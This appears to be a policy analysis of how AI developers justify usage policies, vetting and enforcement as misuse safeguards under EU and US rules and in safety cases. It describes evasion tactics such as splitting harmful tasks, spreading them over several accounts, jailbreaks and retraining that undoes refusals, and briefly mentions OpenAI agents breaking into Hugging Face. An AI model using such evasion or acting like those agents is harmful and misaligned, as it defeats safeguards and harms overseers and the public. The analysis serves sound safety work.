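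The ban treats deployers more leniently than providers. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. An advertising agency that edits ordinary photographs with a poorly protected generator does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude image. This division of responsibility is sensible if the agency cannot inspect the generator, but it gives the agency little reason to choose a safer one. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes a regulator who called the measure "not a strict prohibition" because it depends on a system's purpose and use rather than on the technology.

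The ban also leaves out many of the images that caused the outrage. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions a Grok picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. That picture would probably fall outside the ban, because the recital excludes partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A developer's usage policy can be stricter than the AI Act on such images, but the developer would need its own evidence that the policy works.

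Enforcement has started slowly. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the ban, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint regulators for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta the same day how they keep such apps off their services. App stores may cut off more users than a regulator that pursues websites one by one. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban, which could settle how much weight regulators give to usage restrictions.

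### Evidence under the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Developers must also include their usage policies in the models' technical documentation, but the Act does not specify what a policy must prohibit or how well it must work.

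A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these developers a way to show that they meet their duties. Regulation 2026/1744 describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Signing one does not create a legal presumption of compliance, though developers may rely on a code that has been through an official assessment. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

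Signatories promise safety mitigations that are appropriate and that withstand adversarial pressure, such as attempts to trick or retrain the model. The code's safety chapter gives eight kinds of example, including filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, teaching the model to refuse, and limiting early access to vetted users. Usage policies are not on the list, which is open-ended, so a developer could still propose one, but a prohibition alone does not stop someone willing to ignore it. Vetting and account closures are easier to defend because a developer can test whether a banned customer gets back in.

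The code also requires signatories to monitor their models after release. One method it suggests is collecting information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that result. A developer that does this learns how often people break its rules and what harm follows, which is more useful for a risk case than the text of the policy.

Each signatory must also send the EU's AI Office a report on its model, with a detailed justification for accepting the risks. The report describes the mitigations, their limitations, and conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Signatories must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that someone gets round a mitigation.

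These requirements make it harder for a developer to hide its reliance on other companies. Suppose a developer gives only vetted security firms access to a model's hacking abilities. It sets its limit at 10 serious incidents a year, and expects 6 if every firm guards its access but 15 if one firm in ten lets outsiders in. Because 15 exceeds the limit, the report should name leaked access as a condition under which the justification would fail. The developer then needs evidence that fewer than one firm in ten leaks access, or another safeguard that works when leaks happen.

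Someone at the developer must also be responsible for checking this. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains that the code's eighth commitment divides that work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the security firms, the risk owner might set the access conditions while a separate assurance team checks whether the firms meet them. The check is less reliable if the same manager does both and earns a bonus for new customers.

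### Disclosure in the United States

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report must state the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. The law does not require particular restrictions, and developers do not have to show that anyone follows the ones they set.

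Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate before release, and uses third parties to assess whether they work. This comes closer to requiring evidence, but the law sets no minimum level of effectiveness and lets the developer choose the methods.

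SB 53 could still restrain exaggerated claims, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can bring a case. A developer could have a legal problem as well as a weak risk case if it wrote that its usage policy prevents half of all attempts to misuse its model in cyberattacks when its own records show that most violators carry on. A developer that made the same claim in good faith, and reasonably under the circumstances, would have a defence. The law may also encourage vague statements, because they are harder to prove false.

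New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the developer would have had to defend the effectiveness of its safeguards. The amended act follows California's approach of published frameworks and disclosure, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report serious incidents. Faster reports could help other developers fix the same weakness, but they arrive only after a mitigation has failed.

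In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, revised its voluntary draft guidance on managing misuse risk. NIST recommends that developers match their safeguards to the risk, test them with red teams (groups that try to defeat a system's protections to find weaknesses), and watch for misuse after release.

Red teams are well suited to testing filters and refusals but much less useful for estimating how many people obey a usage policy, because their members have permission to break it and face no penalty if caught. A developer that wants credit for deterrence has to study real customers, for instance by showing a warning to a randomly chosen half of them and comparing how often each half attempts a prohibited use.

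## How developers count these measures in their own risk documents

American law largely lets developers decide how to judge their own mitigations. They explain their methods in frameworks, which describe a company's general approach to severe risks, and in reports on individual models.

A developer may mention the rules of its usage policy in a risk document but base its argument on tests of the model. It may instead count the policy as one of several safeguards, so that its estimate of residual risk depends partly on the policy. Or it may rely almost entirely on the policy for a particular risk, because it has no other safeguard with a known effect on that risk.

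The more incidents a developer relies on its usage policy to prevent, the more it underestimates the risk if the policy doesn't work. Suppose a model would cause 100 incidents a year without safeguards, and the developer assumes that its policy prevents half of the incidents other safeguards miss. If a filter stops 90 incidents, the developer expects 5, but 10 would occur if the policy had no effect. Without the filter, the developer expects 50, but 100 would occur if the policy had no effect.

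OpenAI's documents are a useful example because the company moved one risk, persuasion, out of its main framework and gave its reasons.

### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it prepares for severe risks from its models. In that first version, OpenAI graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. According to the definition that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would reach the critical level for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

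OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) lists usage policies among the company's "deployment mitigations", along with refusals, data redaction, monitoring, enforcement and alerts to partners. OpenAI scored each risk before and after mitigation, and could release a model only if the score after mitigation was medium or lower. The update does not break scores down by measure, so a reader cannot tell whether usage policies ever made the difference between a high score and a medium one.

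On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that no longer included persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle this risk through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release.

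OpenAI combined usage rules with other measures to address the risk from persuasion. It trains its models to follow the Model Spec, and it wrote that it builds in safeguards to support its ban on manipulating political views. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. But its framework no longer set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

### Why OpenAI moved it

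OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. To track a risk, the company must be able to describe how the risk could plausibly lead to such harm and measure the model abilities that would lead to it. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

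OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of them need solutions from society as a whole, such as technical standards for recording where a picture or video came from. OpenAI did not specify in that passage which criterion persuasion fails. The only technical explanation thezvi could find was that it fails the last criterion, because an influence campaign may take months to work and other people can expose it in the meantime.

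This is a reason to leave persuasion out of a document about catastrophes, but it doesn't show that usage rules keep the risk low. A wave of AI-written investment scams that cost victims $5 billion would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the victims would still need effective protection.

The move also meant that the rules and investigations now used for persuasion did not have to meet the framework's requirements for safeguards. For each tracked risk, the framework calls for specific safeguards against every plausible route to severe harm. OpenAI must choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a threshold it has to reach. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the results and advises the company's leadership on release.

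The test also has a weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. Either a 60% or a 99% threshold would satisfy a requirement to have one.

### Arguments over the decision

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and is less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. His view has some merit. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and the same ability could presumably spread such theories. A rule about use can separate good uses from bad ones, which a test of persuasive ability cannot do.

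Others thought OpenAI had misjudged the danger. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several think tanks, argued that persuasion can be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

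Thezvi accepts that a framework may leave out harms that can be fixed after they begin, but doubts that persuasion is one of them. People persuaded by a model may not want the effect reversed, and may resist anyone who tries. Thezvi adds that a company should watch for such an ability long before it becomes dangerous, yet OpenAI did not even include persuasion in the "research categories" it set up for risks it was still learning to measure.

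The determined people who run covert influence operations are the least likely to obey a ban on political manipulation. Usage rules also govern customers, not the model. If a chatbot gradually talks a lonely user out of seeing his friends without anyone asking it to, no customer has broken the ban, and only the model's training addresses the problem.

The Model Spec sets the aim for that training, but a model may fall short of it. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, and under the new text models should help users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the update. A risk case should therefore credit the behaviour OpenAI measures in a model rather than what the Model Spec describes.

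### Evidence that persuasion is measurable

Research published since the decision makes it harder to argue that nobody can test for persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A developer could run a similar trial on a new model before releasing it.

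Such a trial measures ability rather than harm, so high scores would not show that anyone had swung an election. An influence operation also has to find an audience, and the network of 70 fake local news sites that ran on Claude attracted little visible engagement.

Estimates of the remaining harm would still show increases that enforcement records cannot. Suppose that influence operations using today's model would mislead 100,000 people a year, and that usage rules and investigations prevent 30% of this. That leaves 70,000 people misled. If the next model would mislead twice as many and the measures still prevent 30%, 140,000 people would be misled. The developer might ban the same number of accounts in both years, so its enforcement figures would look the same even though the harm had doubled.

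OpenAI's threat reports show that its investigations find real operations, but the company did not publish a detection rate when it moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework.

### Manipulation returns in a second framework

OpenAI now also covers this risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The document covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. It also sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, counting incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework, which excludes persuasion, remains in force.

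The new framework brings back manipulation as a risk, but without a way to measure it. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing before release.

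OpenAI decides whether to accept the residual risk by reviewing the tiers for each kind of risk and adding a safety margin. A reviewer can ask how close a model is to the next tier for cyberattacks, but manipulation has no tier to compare the model with or apply a margin to.

The section on mitigations lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, but no usage policy. The omission is reasonable, because a ban on influence operations does little against determined operators unless someone finds them. The argument therefore depends on how many operations OpenAI detects and how quickly, and the section has no figure for either.

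After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to watch its own models for dangerous behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. This design target covers only the time between detection and alert, so it does not account for behaviour that the system never notices. An auditor could still check whether OpenAI meets it. A similar target for influence operations would be more useful than a general promise to monitor.

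OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the revision to models that approach or cross the old thresholds.

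In February 2025, OpenAI's platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored use and enforced the rules. Teams that run the rules are best placed to say whether they work, but a separate team would better judge how much credit the rules deserve.

### What the documents list and what they measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes practices common among the Forum's members, which by then included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as well as OpenAI. It does not show what each member's own framework contains. The table lists it alongside the OpenAI documents.

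| Document | Usage rules, vetting or customer duties | Risks | Evidence or size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's February 2025 update | Usage policies, with monitoring and enforcement; access limited to trusted users | Cyber, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | Not stated |
| OpenAI's April 2025 framework | Identity checks and possibly limited release | Biological, chemical and cyber | Each safeguard needs a measure and a threshold; general level of assurance not stated |
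| OpenAI's April 2025 announcement | Limits on campaigning and lobbying; misuse investigations | Persuasion | Not stated |
| Frontier Governance Framework (section on mitigations) | No usage policy; monitoring and investigations | All four risks, with manipulation left mainly to monitoring | Not stated |
| The Forum's 2025 report | Acceptable-use policies as a guide to vetting; identity checks; security duties for trusted users | CBRN, cyber, autonomous behaviour | Not stated |

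The February 2025 update treats the usage policy as one layer of mitigation. The Forum's report treats it more as background, because it helps developers decide whom to trust but does not itself block anything. The April 2025 announcement comes closest to relying on usage rules alone to mitigate a risk. The usage policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic contain duties for deployers to have a professional review the output, but none of the documents counts these duties as mitigation.

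The Forum cites evidence for technical safeguards, such as tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers. The classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, which is a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The Forum describes no comparable trial of an acceptable-use policy.

Some developers explain their reasoning more fully. Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4 explained why the company considered the residual risk low enough. The Forum notes that the report also listed operating requirements that Anthropic must keep meeting for the safeguards to stay effective. A usage policy would benefit from the same treatment. For instance, a developer could state that its risk estimate holds only while it acts on at least half of all violations within a week.

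### Why layers can fail together

The Forum acknowledges that technical safeguards have weaknesses. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but a user may put the same knowledge back in a prompt or through further training. A few dozen harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse. Human reviewers judge unclear cases better than software but are slow. Developers therefore combine several measures rather than depend on any one.

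As an extra layer, a usage policy helps only if it stops people whom the other layers miss. The Forum warns that users can get past some classifiers by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Using several accounts also protects a user from bans, so the same tactic can defeat both measures.

If the people who evade the classifier also evade enforcement, the usage policy adds no protection beyond the classifier. A risk case that multiplies the two failure rates therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent.

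Some developers and outside researchers have begun building models of residual risk that could handle this. The Forum describes models that compare the harm with and without safeguards and show which assumptions matter most. These models use data on how much effort it takes to defeat each safeguard, and expert estimates of how many attackers there are, what resources they have and how long they will keep trying.

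A developer could include a usage policy in such a model by lowering the estimated number of attackers. If experts expect 200 people to attempt an attack and the policy would dissuade 10 of them, the developer would enter 190. Risk could fall by less than 5%, since the people who give up easily are probably the least capable. The developer would also have to say whom it expects to deter, which it doesn't have to do when it only lists the policy as a mitigation.

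### Trusted customers with fewer safeguards

Contracts and vetting matter most when a developer relaxes its technical safeguards for selected customers. The Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need a model that will discuss dangerous pathogens to help them develop vaccines. Safety researchers may also need a version that refuses less. Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions for some customers. A headline in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* refers to GPT-5.6-cyber, a model that OpenAI made less restricted for trusted security researchers.

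Developers also use vetting in the opposite way, to limit who gets a powerful model at all. OpenAI's February 2025 update mentions restricting access to trusted users as a form of containment. Vetting adds a layer of protection to the normal filters unless the developer switches them off for those users. In that case, vetting has to prevent the misuse that the filters would have blocked.

A developer that removes a filter for trusted users may rely heavily on vetting to limit harm. Suppose it has a million ordinary users, of whom 1 in 1,000 is malicious and makes ten harmful requests. The filter lets 1% of these requests through, so the model gives 100 harmful answers. The developer then gives 1,000 trusted users a version without the filter. If vetting achieves nothing, one of them is malicious and receives ten harmful answers. The trusted group is one-thousandth the size of the ordinary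 user base, but it increases the number of harmful answers by a tenth.

Vetting would have to keep out 99 of every 100 malicious applicants for a trusted user to be no riskier than an ordinary one. Even that would be enough only if each harmful answer were equally dangerous, and a model with fewer restrictions might give malicious users much more useful help. A developer might still accept the extra risk because the same access helps defenders find security flaws or speeds up work on a vaccine.

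The Forum suggests identity checks that make it hard for one person to open several accounts. It also suggests requiring trusted users to follow good security practices, because an attacker may steal an honest customer's access, and even careful vetting does not prevent that. Thezvi expects identity checks and the other safeguards in OpenAI's framework to make misuse much harder, but thinks they probably only delay it.

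A developer can partly make up for missing filters by monitoring for signs of misuse, such as logins from unexpected places or unusual patterns of requests. But the Forum says detailed monitoring may be unsuitable for customers who handle sensitive or classified information. Such a customer could have both weaker filters and less monitoring, so the developer would rely mostly on the contract and the initial vetting. Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military shows how long a customer can breach a supplier's terms when the supplier cannot see the customer's data.

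A risk case should therefore estimate the risk from trusted customers separately. If the developer tests its filters and reports the result for the whole service, it will wrongly count the filters as a safeguard on these customers' use.

### What experts thought in 2024

Before most of these documents appeared, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts to rate 27 measures (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). They approached 303 people, and 76 completed the survey. Most respondents came from universities and non-profits, and only 7.9% worked in industry. They judged whether each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other public health threats, and harmful bias.

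Experts gave mixed ratings to enforcing usage policies that prohibit high-stakes applications, with checks on customers' identities. Several thought this could help with risks to critical infrastructure and CBRN threats but would help less with risks to democratic processes and bias, which are harder to define. Many also doubted that developers could enforce such bans against determined people or users of open-weight models. Some worried that a ban would reduce scrutiny of the uses it didn't cover, or would block valuable uses in healthcare.

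OpenAI later relied on usage rules to limit the risk that persuasion poses to democratic processes, one of the areas where experts expected such rules to help least. By contrast, at least 70% of respondents agreed that risk assessments before release would reduce the risk in each of the four areas, though several commented that these assessments suit concrete dangers better than diffuse ones like harm to democracy. Many had the same doubt about filters. The survey therefore supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is hard to test for, but gives little support to its choice of usage rules.

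The ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher when experts chose the ten measures that would work best together. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the ban may be more effective alongside other measures, but they warn that some differences between the two rankings could come from inconsistent answers to a long survey. Identity checks on customers did worse. About 9% of respondents, or roughly seven people, considered them infeasible, the highest share for any measure. Experts expected the checks to deter less sophisticated offenders but not governments or skilled attackers.

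The ratings are opinions from two years ago, and they leave out the main uncertainty about usage rules, which is how well developers enforce them. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. A respondent who thought developers would catch only one violator in ten had to ignore that belief when rating.

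## The evidence that would justify credit

The experts who rated usage policies in 2024 could assume good enforcement, but a developer that wants credit for its policy has to show that it works. The most developed method for doing so is the safety case.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one setting, such as "this assistant will cause fewer than ten serious incidents a year". The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence or openly state it as an assumption. The developer also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an earlier AI safety case for skipping this explanation. That safety case presented evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two.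 Citing a count of bans to show that fraud is rare leaves the same gap.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters in a worked example about a company that uses AI agents, including that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using the agents. An open defeater doesn't mean that a case will fail. It usually shows where the developer needs more evidence, but according to the paper, more evidence cannot resolve this one. This defeater matters for human review because a clinician who checks a tool's output carefully in the first month may trust the tool by the tenth.

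### The example case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a complete example, written with help from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer claims that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

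The developer first measures how much effort misuse takes. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfils and how long it takes to get past the safeguards. It hires testers who are more skilled than novices and pays them for success, so that the results are more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it.

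An "uplift model" then turns effort into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success after spending time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long people persist before giving up. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards lower p(t) because time spent evading them brings a person no closer to success.

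Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and half the people give up after 10 weeks and the other half after 20. The safeguards double the time everything takes, so people achieve in 20 weeks what they would achieve in 10 without them. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| | Success after 10 weeks | Success after 20 weeks | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | 6% | 0.8 |
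| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 30% | 4.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 4% | 10% | 1.4 |

The assistant adds 3.2 attacks a year without safeguards and 0.6 with them. The developer multiplies each number by D to get the expected harm.

### Where bans and usage rules enter

The text of a usage policy earns no credit in this calculation, but it can define what the safeguards have to achieve. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests turning a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer then tests whether the safeguards meet that requirement.

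The main test counts bans as lost time. The developer lets the red team keep its accounts, but tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to open a new account to their scores. To estimate that time, the developer has a separate red team try to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. If opening a new account takes three days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the developer adds 15 days. If accounts are cheap and quick to obtain in bulk, as the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts suggest, bans add very little time.

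The number of attempts is fixed in the model. To account for deterrence, a developer would have to lower that number, and would need evidence before doing so.

### Keeping the estimate current

A safeguard that works at release may fail once many more people look for weaknesses. The developer in the example therefore keeps its red team working and lets it use any jailbreaks that appear online or on black markets. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the result as a continuous signal of risk. If the forecast approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.

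Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a new jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to finish an attempt. A month would be far too long for harm that takes only days to cause, and they leave this problem open.

In the example, the developer cites its own written procedure to show that it will respond within a month. Like a usage policy, the procedure is a rule, and citing it doesn't show that the developer will follow it. Results from the practice drills that Clymer and colleagues recommend would be better evidence. Most of the model's other inputs come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

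Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision instead of informing it. They argue that AI safety cases focus too much on release and should cover a system from its design until it goes out of use.

Developers still fall far short of the standard in the example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the developers it reviewed proved that its safeguards against misuse met its own thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its first guidelines cover training rather than release.

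### A scale of evidence for usage rules

The example covers novices who attempt a catastrophe, but usage rules also apply to careless hospitals and marketing firms. There appears to be no published standard for how much credit such rules should get for each kind of evidence. The scale below is based on the experiments, enforcement data and engineering practice already described, and its limits are matters of judgement.

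| Evidence | Credit it supports | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the rule | None | Nobody |
| Proof that the rule reached and bound the actor | At most about a fifth of the harm | Careless actors |
| Records of enforcement | The harm that known violators would have gone on to cause | The violators it stopped |
| Measured detection, speed and return rates | The reduction calculated from those rates | Careless and determined actors in the traffic it measured |
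| Independent checks of deployers, with incident data | The errors that deployers demonstrably prevent | Careless deployers |

The text earns no credit because, although some people obey rules that nobody enforces, it provides no way to estimate how many.

To prove that a rule reached and bound someone, a developer could record which version each customer accepted and test whether deployers' products display the required notices. The limit of a fifth matches the better results from the experiments on posted rules and direct requests. It is a maximum because compliance can be far lower, as it was with journals' rules on disclosing AI use. The developer gets no credit at this stage for determined fraudsters, however clearly they accepted the terms.

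Enforcement records should include the date of each sanction, the reason for it and how the developer found the violation. In *F3. Process for terms of service enforcement*, Ranking Digital Rights asks technology companies to disclose how they find violations, for example whether staff or other users spotted the problem. A developer can claim credit only for stopping operations that it finds. If it closes a scam operation that was defrauding 50 people a month and would probably have continued for six months, it can claim about 300 prevented frauds, less any that the scammers commit after moving to another account or another company's model.

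A developer that measures its detection rate, its speed and the share of violators who return can put those figures into the reduction formula. It should use the cautious end of each range, and it needs to measure each kind of misuse separately. Random checks are one way to find what a detector misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that when OpenAI monitors its own models, it sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen for further review.

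These figures apply only where the developer measured them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a developer offers a model, because access tiers and platforms can have different protections.

Duties such as human review need independent checks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information available after release into data on how companies integrate and use a model, data on individual applications, and data on impacts and incidents. An audit of a medical application can establish whether clinicians review its output, and incident data can show whether patients are safer as a result.

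More evidence of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. For example, collecting more signed contracts does not give a developer evidence that anyone carried out a review.

### When a developer may rely on a deployer

In the example safety case, the developer argues that its safeguards will stay in place because no outsider is likely to have both a motive and the ability to remove them. That argument fails for human review, because a clinic can stop reviewing whenever it likes and saves money by doing so.

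A developer can justify relying on a deployer only if the deployer knows the developer is relying on it, has agreed to this, can do the task, submits to checks, and loses access if it fails.

Existing contracts rarely meet even the condition that the deployer know what the risk case assumes about it. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review certain output, but it does not state how many errors Anthropic expects the reviewer to catch, if Anthropic has such a figure. If a clinic knew that a risk case assumed its staff would catch 90% of errors, it could reply that they would not catch that many.

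Someone who controls staffing should agree to the terms, because a software engineer who accepts them may bind the company legally but cannot add another clinician to the rota. The reviewing clinician also needs enough time, the authority to overrule the model and some idea of the mistakes it tends to make. The developer can check whether these arrangements are adequate by testing reviewers in their normal working conditions.

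Developers do not always require deployers to keep the records needed to check compliance. Anthropic advises companies that use its API to store an identifier with each request and to consider assigning one to each user. Companies may also pass the user identifiers to Anthropic, and should scramble them first to protect privacy. These records help trace a user who breaks the rules, but to verify that someone reviewed an answer, the developer would also need to know who opened it and when.

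The threat to remove access must be believable. A developer may hesitate to cut off a hospital, and the hospital will know this. A narrower threat, such as switching off only the feature that needs review, would be easier to carry out. The contract could also require the hospital to keep a manual procedure ready.

### Counting one classifier twice

Developers often use the same classifier to block harmful requests and to decide whom to ban. In the example safety case, the classifier rejects a request and logs the incident, and repeated incidents lead to suspension and then a ban. A developer might list the classifier in its risk case as a technical safeguard and the bans separately as enforcement of its usage policy.

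Suppose 100 users each send 10 harmful requests, and the classifier blocks 90% of the 1,000 requests, letting 100 through. The developer then reduces the estimate from 100 to 10, claiming that its enforcement also detects 90% of violations. But those detected violations are the same 900 requests that the classifier already blocked.

Bans can still add something, because they stop a user's later requests. How much they add depends on why the classifier misses.

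| | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 |
| Developer's claim, with the classifier counted twice | 10 |
| With bans, if misses are random | About 33 |
| With bans, if 10 users have a reliable jailbreak | 100 |

If each request has an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, and the developer bans users after three blocked requests, each user gets an average of a third of a request answered before being banned. Across 100 users, that is about 33 answered requests, as long as none of them return. But if 10 of those users know a jailbreak that always works, the classifier never logs their requests and they never lose their accounts. The developer then bans only the other 90, whose requests were already failing.

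Clymer and colleagues avoid the mistake by adding the effect of bans to the same measure of effort instead of multiplying two percentages. They add no time for bans when a tester's jailbreak goes unnoticed. Another solution is to switch safeguards off one at a time. When AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI selectively disabled some mitigations and enforcement so that the testers could examine the parts separately.

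The same error can occur wherever two claims depend on one source of evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists one such case as a defeater, in which two claims about what a model cannot do rest on the same evaluation method.

### A worked case: the triage tool

Suppose a deployer sells clinics a tool that reads patients' messages and ranks them as emergency, same-day or routine. Each year, it would wrongly rank 400 seriously ill patients as routine. The developer of the underlying model claims that clinicians review every ranking before the tool acts on it. Nobody would review the rankings without the contract that requires it. In an earlier trial, clinicians caught 90% of such errors, so the developer concludes in its risk case that review prevents 360 of them and leaves 40, which is below its limit of 250 for this tool. All the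 numbers are invented.

The claim combines several smaller ones, each of which could fail.

| What has to be true | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician opens every ranking in time | Contract, deployer's statement | The tool sends rankings automatically when staff are busy |
| The reviewer is qualified | Staff list | Receptionists share a clinician's login |
| The reviewer catches 90% of errors | Earlier trial | Clinicians in the trial had more time or easier cases |
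| Corrections reach patients in time | None | Corrected cases wait in a queue overnight |

Before an audit, the developer can prove only that the deployer accepted the duty. On the scale above, the developer could then assume at most that a fifth of the rankings get a proper review. Review would prevent 72 errors and leave 328, which is over the limit. The one-fifth figure comes from experiments on very different people, so it is a cautious placeholder rather than a prediction about this deployer. The developer could start with a pilot covering a tenth of the patients, which would leave only 40 errors a year even if no one reviewed any rankings.

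During the pilot, an independent auditor adds 200 messages from invented patients, each with a dangerously wrong ranking. Clinicians know that tests take place but not which messages are tests. The tool releases 50 of the rankings unopened because it is set to send any ranking nobody has reviewed within 30 minutes. Clinicians open the other 150 and catch 110 of the errors.

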